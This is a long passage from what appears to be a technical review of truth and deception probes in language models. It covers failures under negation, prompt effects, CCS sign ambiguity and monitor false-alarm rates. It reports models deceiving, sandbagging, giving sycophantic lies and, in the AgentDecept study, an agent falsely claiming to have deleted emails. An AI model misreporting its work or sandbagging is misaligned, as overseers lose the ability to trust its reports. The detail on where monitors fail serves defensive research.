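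From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked well on both kinds of statement. The inverted probes could not be identified from the affirmative results alone.

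Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variance related to truth lies along each direction.

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.38 | About 0.1 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 |

By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. If the shares are proportional to squared lengths, t_P is about 1.9 times as long as t_G at layer 7. If t_G has length 1, a true negated statement would score about −2.8, close to the first row of the earlier table. At layer 12, the lengths are equal and the score is 0, so the affirmative probe should perform at chance there. That fits an inversion up to layer 10 and a recovery soon after. The shares add up to less than 1 at both layers, so the two directions don't account for all the differences between true and false statements.

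Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where the two directions are about equally strong. The formula can still describe other layers, but researchers have to remeasure the lengths at each one.

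The evidence for a transition is good, because Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence of opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions in another model. But its depth varies. Vicidomini found a strong inversion about halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it isn't safe to always choose a middle layer. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and read only the last token of each prompt.

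The early probes separated true from false almost perfectly on the affirmative test, where all the statements have the same polarity. The early layers must therefore already contain some information about whether the city and the country belong together. Poulis and colleagues describe these probes as capturing sentence polarity, a surface feature, which can't be quite right. A better description is that the model has retrieved the association but has not yet combined it with "not". An early probe may be detecting real knowledge, even though it gives the wrong answer for every negated statement.

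A probe can fail to generalise without reversing its predictions. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, which is close to chance, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists.

### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

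In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute that better probes would solve the problem. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Layer | Topics passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 12, 13 | 0 |
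| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 13, 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 12, 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 | 6 |

More capable models passed on more topics. For Llama-2-13B-Chat and more capable models, the choice among the four types of probe made almost no difference, even though one was a nonlinear network. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models themselves, which represent truth differently for affirmative and negated statements.

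They are right that changing the type of probe is unlikely to help. But they read only one layer of each model, which they chose by comparing the variance between true and false statements with the variance within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, this selected layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong in the instruct version. An affirmative probe should perform near chance there, slightly above 0.5 on some topics and slightly below on others, so passing four topics out of six is unsurprising. Llama-2-13B also passed four, at layer 13. Marks and Tegmark found roughly perpendicular directions for affirmative and negated city statements at layer 12 of that model.

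Both models may therefore have a consistent truth direction in later layers. Bao and colleagues also read the activations after 33 layers in the 70-billion-parameter models, but after only 12 or 13 in the smaller models. Their results could reflect how early a model applies "not", rather than whether it does so at all. Repeating the experiment at every layer would help to distinguish these explanations.

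The pass mark also does not distinguish chance performance from a reversal. An AUROC of 0.49 (about chance) and one of 0.01 (a reversal) both count as failures, while 0.51 counts as a success. Llama-2-7B could have failed for either reason. On five of the six topics, the layer that Bao and colleagues used barely separated true statements from false ones.

They left out the classifier from *Truth is Universal*, partly because it behaved much like a difference-of-means probe in a trial on Llama-3.1-8B. But the training data in that trial contained both affirmative and negated statements. The formula predicts that the two methods find nearly the same direction on such data, because balanced data cancel t_P. The trial therefore does not show that a probe trained only on affirmative statements would do as well.

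Training on only one polarity makes t_G and t_P impossible to tell apart, which is a fault in the data. Whether this ruins the probe depends on the lengths of the two vectors, which vary with the model and the layer. So the failure of a probe trained on affirmative statements to classify negated ones is not evidence that the model lacks a general truth direction. Similarly, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and sycophancy probes failed on factual truth, but training on all the domains together still found a direction that worked across them.

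### Premises and instructions

The text before a statement can also change the score a truth probe gives it. Often it should, because a premise can make a conclusion more or less likely. Schouten and colleagues tested whether probes respond sensibly to premises. Their prompts contained a school science question, one or more premises marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed answer. For example, the premises "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and "December is during the winter for New York" count against the answer that New York has its shortest days in June.

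At layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without any premises gave the answer an average probability of 0.50 when tested without premises. The average was 0.78 after premises that supported the answer and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. The probe had thus learned a direction that responds to relevant context, even though its training data contained none.

But irrelevant context had effects of a similar size. Replacing the premises with random characters changed the score 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated facts changed it 0.90 times as much. For a probe trained with premises present and read at layer 18, the ratios fell to 0.52 and 0.58. These ratios don't measure the direction of the change, so irrelevant text may raise some scores and lower others.

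As a second test of negation, some prompts marked a supporting premise as incorrect. The average score then fell from 0.78 to 0.59, which is still above the score without any premise. The model may have partly ignored the word "incorrect", or it may have relied on its own knowledge that the premise is true, which would be reasonable for a fact about New York. Both explanations are consistent with the score.

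In another experiment, Schouten and colleagues showed that a probe's direction affects how Llama-2-13B uses premises. When they shifted the activations of correct premises towards "false" along this direction, the scores of answers that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the scores of answers that the premises contradicted rose.

These results show that context moves statements along a truth direction, but not that it reverses the direction. If a premise shifts all statements equally, their order and the AUROC stay the same, even though many may cross a fixed threshold. This may explain why Bao and colleagues found truth probes less sensitive to context. In their multiple-choice test, the results were almost the same whether all five worked examples in the prompt were correct or three were wrong.

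Instructions in the prompt can rotate the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those found without instructions, and a probe trained without instructions did much worse at some layers. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence also changed the directions, but less. When they kept the question and removed "Answer:", the directions closely matched those found without instructions. It is safest to train a probe on the same prompt format and token position it will be used on.

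### Training and testing a probe on both polarities

A balanced dataset contains four versions of each fact: true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated. Equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancel t_P. Equal numbers of true and false statements within each polarity prevent the probe from using the word "not" as a clue. Randomly generated negations break this second condition because most of them are true. For example, "Paris is not in [country]" is true for almost any country. If 50 of 100 affirmative statements and 80 of 100 negated ones are true, then 62% of the true statements contain "not", compared with 29% of the false ones, and a probe can gain accuracy by treating "not" as a sign of truth.

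All four versions of a fact should go into either the training set or the test set, so that the probe isn't tested on a city and country it was trained on. The dataset should also include opposites without "not", such as "larger" and "smaller". Even then, balancing only removes features that change sign between the groups. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from closely related features such as "commonly believed", which would match the label in all four versions.

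The next step is to train a probe at every layer on the activations at a token that is the same in every statement. The final full stop works well. Vicidomini found that without the full stop, activations at the last word could partly separate true from false statements even before the first layer, with an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models. This happens because the last word differs between the two statements in a pair.

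The researcher should then compute the AUROC at each layer, separately for affirmative and negated statements, and choose a layer where both values are high. The researcher still needs to test the chosen layer's probe on new facts, because the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. Training another probe on affirmative statements alone shows where t_P dominates.

Evaluating a probe on affirmative and negated statements together can hide the fact that it ranks the negated ones backwards. With t_P of length 2 and no noise, the affirmative probe gives affirmative statements a score of 5 if they are true and −5 if they are false, but gives negated statements −3 if they are true and 3 if they are false. If the four groups are equally large, a random true statement scores above a random false one in three of the four possible pairings of groups. The combined AUROC is therefore 0.75,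 which looks like the result of a mediocre but usable probe. With a threshold of 0, the combined accuracy is 50%, which is no better than chance. The separate AUROCs are 1 for affirmative statements and 0 for negated ones.

Researchers should report an AUROC well below 0.5 as a finding, and how far below it must be depends on the size of the test. Poulis and colleagues used 478 test statements. If half of those are true, the AUROC of a probe with no information has a standard error of about 0.026, so 0.45 is on the edge of what chance would produce and 0.08 is far outside it. When the AUROC is clearly below chance, researchers should also compare probes fitted to each polarity, as in the Othello test. A cosine near −1 between the two probes means that t_P is much longer than t_G at that layer, and a later layer may give a better probe.

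Reversing the probe's output whenever a statement contains "not" is a poor substitute for training on both kinds of statement. A statement can be negative without that word, as in "Paris lies outside Japan", and a long sentence may negate only one of its parts. The correction would have to depend on whether the model treats the statement as affirmative or negated, and Bürger lists reading this reliably from the activations as an open problem.

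## Reading the low end of a probe for honesty, deception or intent

A truth probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can rank true statements above false ones in each group, but it also scores recipes, questions and lines of code, which are neither true nor false. Some of these texts will get low scores. Probes for honesty and deception have the same problem. Anyone who treats a low honesty score as evidence of lying, or a low deception score as evidence of honesty, assumes that the text belongs to one of the two classes in the training data.

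### Three classes on one line

Suppose a network represents honesty and deception with two perpendicular features. Honest answers have an average activation vector of (2, 0), deceptive answers (0, 2), and unrelated texts such as recipes (0, 0). A researcher who trains a difference-of-means probe has to choose which two classes to compare. The table shows the average scores for each choice, with the probe's direction scaled to length 1.

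| Classes compared | Honest | Deceptive | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive minus honest | −1.4 | +1.4 | 0 |
| Deceptive minus unrelated | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Honest minus unrelated | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained on honest texts and unrelated ones, such as recipes, detects honesty well, but its low scores don't distinguish lies from recipes. If the probe is trained on deceptive and unrelated texts instead, its low scores don't distinguish honest answers from recipes. A probe trained on deceptive and honest answers separates all three classes, but the threshold determines whether it classifies recipes as honest or deceptive. The next table assumes that scores vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5.

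| Threshold | Deceptive flagged | Honest flagged | Unrelated flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Over 99.9% | 3% | 84% |
| 0 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 97% | Under 0.1% | 16% |

All three thresholds work well on the two training classes, so a researcher who tests only those classes has little reason to prefer one. The choice matters much more in use. If a monitor scores 10,000 texts, 10 of them deceptive and the rest recipes, a threshold of 0.5 flags about 1,600, of which only about 10 are deceptive. A threshold high enough to flag just 1% of recipes catches only 69% of deceptive answers.

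### True, false and neither

Truth probes provide the best evidence on how a third class behaves. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, wrote 22,655 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. About 36% are true, 36% are false and 28% are neither. Those that are neither use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned anything that supports either this statement or its negation, though one could call the statement false.

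The study tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three of its probes were trained only on true and false statements: a difference of means, the classifier from *Truth is Universal* and a supervised version of principal component analysis. Conformal prediction let these probes abstain by using held-out examples to convert each score into a set of plausible labels. A statement counted as "neither" if its set contained both labels or was empty. Even so, the probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false.

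Probes trained on all three classes ("true", "false" and "neither") did substantially better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL, trains a separate probe to distinguish each class from the other two, then combines the probes' scores. It also uses every token in the statement. Binary probes did much worse when applied to every token, partly because they gave confident scores to words such as "the" and "city", which come before the statement has made any claim. A low score can therefore result from applying a probe to the wrong token or to the wrong kind of text.

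The "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report an effective rank of 1.93 for the two sAwMIL directions and 1.73 for those of a simpler three-class probe. A rank of 1 would mean the two directions lie on a single line, and 2 would mean they are perpendicular and equal in length. If they used the common entropy-based definition and directions of length 1, the cosines are roughly −0.5 and −0.8.

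They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites. But the choice of contrast class could produce the same result. Suppose that a network does store truth on a bipolar axis t, and also has a perpendicular feature u for familiar names. If t and u have length 1 and k is the strength of familiarity, the class averages are

true = t + ku,  false = −t + ku,  neither = 0.

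With equally large classes, the difference between true statements and everything else is 1.5t + 0.5ku, and the difference for false statements is −1.5t + 0.5ku. The cosine between these two directions is

(k² − 9)/(k² + 9).

This value is −0.8 when k = 1 and −0.5 when k is about 1.7, even though true and false are exact opposites along t. So the experiment is good evidence that "neither" needs its own class, but weaker evidence about the geometry of truth. A more direct test would fit a direction to the true and false statements alone and check whether the invented statements fall near the middle.

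### Why unsupervised probes have no preferred sign

Labels at least determine which end of a probe is which. Some methods look for a truth direction without labels, and these do not determine which end means true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best known of them, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which is designed to find what a model knows even when its output is false.

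CCS turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation vector from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" vector from the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", training minimises the average of

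[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Suppose p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1 for the question about cats, which gives a loss of 0.01. Reversing the sign of the probe's direction and bias turns every probability p into 1 − p. The probe now gives "Yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.9, which is wrong, but the loss is still 0.01.

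The loss is not symmetric when the probabilities don't add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.13, while the reversed probabilities, 0.1 and 0.7, give 0.05. The loss is only favouring lower probabilities, so the difference doesn't help find the right sign. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, removed this asymmetry by using a symmetric version of the loss.

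Other unsupervised methods have the same ambiguity. A principal component is a direction of greatest variance, and data vary equally along v and −v. Clustering produces two unlabeled groups. Schouten and colleagues propose a variant of CCS that makes the two versions of a statement mirror images of each other, but its formula uses the direction w only in the product wwᵀ, which is the same for −w.

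### How researchers choose the sign

The usual solution is to use a few labels. Burns and colleagues scored both possible labellings on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. On average, CCS reached 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Classifying by the principal component of the differences between paired texts reached 70.1%, so most of the performance doesn't depend on the CCS loss.

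Choosing the better labelling on the test set keeps accuracy at or above 50%. With 400 test questions, this raises the expected accuracy of random guessing only to about 52%. The more serious problem is that the rule hides reversals. If a probe trained on film reviews is 20% accurate on another dataset, the rule flips its labels and gives 80%. Burns and colleagues found that CCS transfers well between datasets, but if they applied the rule there too, we can't tell from their results whether the sign stayed the same.

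Fixing the sign once on separate labelled examples and then keeping it is safer. If a probe is 71% accurate with the correct sign, a single label will give that sign 71% of the time, and the majority of 11 labels will give it about 93% of the time. For GPT-J, where CCS averaged 61.7% accuracy, 11 labels would give the correct sign only about 79% of the time.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to determine the sign without labels. If a probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" produces a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This works in principle because the result of "and" depends differently on truth and falsehood, whereas negation merely swaps them. But they don't test the method experimentally, and it requires the model to represent the truth of the combined statement. The result could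 also be wrong if the probe responds to something else about longer sentences.

Fixing the sign doesn't help if the probe detects the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe that detects any yes/no property of the questions can minimise the CCS loss. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the language model Chinchilla. The probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to about 50%, while many of them identified the added word perfectly. This failure differs from a reversal because flipping the sign leaves an accuracy of 50% unchanged.

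Another experiment inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the sentiment. If Alice's opinions were less random, choosing the probe's sign by accuracy could make matters worse. If she is wrong on 80% of the labelled reviews, a probe for her opinion is 20% accurate, so the researcher flips it and reports 80% accuracy. The flipped probe looks like a decent truth probe but is wrong on every review that Alice gets right.

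### Deception probes and the role a model is playing

Most deception probes are trained with labels, but the labels often come from the instruction the model was given. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model the same factual statements after prompts to pretend to be honest or deceptive, then trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation), but it sometimes also flagged completely honest responses.

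Natarajan and colleagues trained probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, leaving text such as "The blue whale is the...", so that the probes couldn't use the truth of the finished sentence. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. Several of these come from MASK, a benchmark that uses pressure to get models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly. The table gives AUROCs for five of the datasets, and the middle column shows what the default probe would have scored with its sign flipped.

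| Dataset | Default prompts | Default, flipped | Best specific prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.626 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.482 | 0.657 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.435 | 0.727 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.158 | 0.901 |
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0.985 |

On MASK's known facts, the default probe scores honest answers as more deceptive than lies more than half the time. Flipping its sign would give 78% of the improvement from the best prompts, but would ruin the results on other datasets. The figures for the best prompts are optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the prompts separately for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance raised the average AUROC over all ten datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721.

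One example, which may show why the ranking reverses, has a prompt that tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flags a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies correctly classifies it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to whether the answer suits the role. Lampinen and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for their role-play reversals.

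The default probe also gave many false alarms on fiction, which is neither honest nor deceptive in the usual sense. In one analysis, Natarajan and colleagues measured scores relative to each probe's median on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses. About half of the ordinary responses therefore have negative scores, and a negative score means "lower than a typical response". The researchers did not test whether responses further below zero are more honest.

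### When a true statement counts as a lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a larger reversal. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes for one kind transferred well to the others. The researchers also placed true and false statements after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user in this setting expects false statements, they labelled the true ones as lies and the false ones as honest. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary truth datasets.

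Much of this reversal comes from the labels. If the request had no effect on the model's truth direction, a probe trained with the opposite labels would learn that direction backwards, and its AUROC would be near 0. If the direction instead followed what the user expects, the AUROC would be near 1. The actual AUROC, 0.28, is closer to the first case but fits neither. Probes trained on ordinary truth and tested on the relabelled statements were close to chance.

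The deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues tested use almost the same request but label the statements differently.

| Statement after the request to be dishonest | Is it true? | Label in a deception probe | Label based on the user's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Deceptive | Lie |
| Paris is in Japan | No | Deceptive | Honest |

A false statement is thus labeled "deceptive" in one training set and "honest" in the other. Two probes trained on these labels could classify it differently even if both learned their labels correctly. A researcher needs to know which definition the labels follow before calling a low score an error.

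Ying and colleagues also compared each probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the test domain, using a cosine weighted by how much the test data vary along each direction. This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so a clearly negative value is a sign of a reversal. The close fit is partly expected, because a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, and correlating with its scores is almost the same as correlating with the labels.

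### Failures that flipping the sign can't fix

Truth probes perform near chance on sycophantic lies, so their failure there is not a reversal. Ying and colleagues asked Llama science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. The truth probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, and flipping the probes would lower it to about 0.45. Training on all the domains together works, so the activations do contain the information.

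The gap between the two kinds of truth seems to grow during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. In a separate comparison, probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. Both results are above chance.

A probe can also rank examples very well and still be hard to use. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or deleting emails, and then report to the user. An automated auditor compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. One agent used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails.

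Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect such reports. On 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without one, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. The table shows how many of the 37 it caught at different thresholds.

| False alarms per neutral turn | Runs with a false claim caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns are independent, a 16-turn honest run has a 15% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 1% per turn, and a 56% chance at 5% per turn. The probe's sign is right here, and the problem is that the scores of ordinary turns and false claims overlap. The exact rates are also uncertain because there were only 37 positive runs.

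The probe's score for a run is the highest score among the agent's tokens. A low score therefore means that no token resembled the false claims in the training data. An agent can also mislead by leaving something out, so a low score isn't evidence that the report was complete. Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes for concealment and evasive wording, but including those categories added only two positive runs to the test.

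### What negative steering can show

Steering may not directly test the low end, because suppressing a trait is not the same as producing its opposite. If adding a direction makes a model more deceptive, subtracting it might make the model less deceptive without making it more honest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a persona vector, a difference of means for a character trait that software can extract automatically from a description of the trait. Adding a negative multiple of the vector suppresses the trait, and researchers can use this to counteract unwanted changes from further training.

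Suppose flattering responses average +2 on a sycophancy vector and neutral responses score 0. Subtracting the vector from a flattering response can bring it back to 0. Subtracting the same amount from a neutral response moves it to −2, a score that no training text had. The model might become blunt, hostile or incoherent, and we can't predict which by comparing flattering with neutral responses.

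Later work on the "Big Five" personality traits extracts a separate vector for each end of each trait, which avoids assuming, for example, that introversion is the negative of extraversion. The cosine between the two vectors would help test that assumption, but only if each vector comes from contrasting text from its end of the trait with neutral text. If extraverted and introverted text are contrasted with each other, the two vectors will be opposite by construction.

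Existing steering tests of truth directions don't settle what the low end means either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered both ways and measured how much more the probability of a correct ending changed than the probability of a random one. But their measure combines the two signs into one difference, so a large effect could come from one sign alone. It also takes the absolute value, so a "true" direction that made correct endings less likely would score just as well.

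*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports its main steering results for Llama 3.1 8B at a single coefficient, −2. Most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The coefficient may be negative only by convention, because lying is the positive class in the sycophancy data. Without matching results at +2, the experiment doesn't show whether opposite signs have opposite effects.

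### Little evidence about intent

Intent is harder to label than truth, because two models can make the same false statement for different reasons. Natarajan and colleagues argue that their probes capture the intent to deceive, because only the prompt differs between conditions, not the statement. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

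However, the researchers supplied these statements, so the model didn't choose to make them. The label records which instruction preceded the statement, so a probe could succeed by detecting a role or the wording of the prompt. The importance of the prompts fits either explanation. Probes trained on control prompts, such as jokes and role-play, clustered separately from the deception probes, which is some evidence for a more specific signal. When Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe ranked among the top three on half of the datasets.

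The sycophancy data come closer to intent, because the model wrote the answers itself and had earlier given different ones. But changing an answer after an apparent expert disagrees can be reasonable, and the model switched more often when it was less confident. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only confident answers or only questions the model had first answered correctly, so honest uncertainty is a less likely explanation. They mention intent only as a concept that future work could study in the same way.

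Zhang and colleagues state that their auditor judges observable reports, not the agent's intent. They trained the agent probes on the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, and didn't read the activations of the agents that wrote the reports. GLM-4.7-Flash's activations can show that a report conflicts with the record, but not why the agent wrote it.

None of these evaluations justifies reading a very low deception score as a sign of good intentions. A direct test would record a model's activations when it makes the same false statement by mistake, at a user's request, and on its own initiative to gain something. It would also need honest statements and texts that make no claim, to show which of these groups score lowest.
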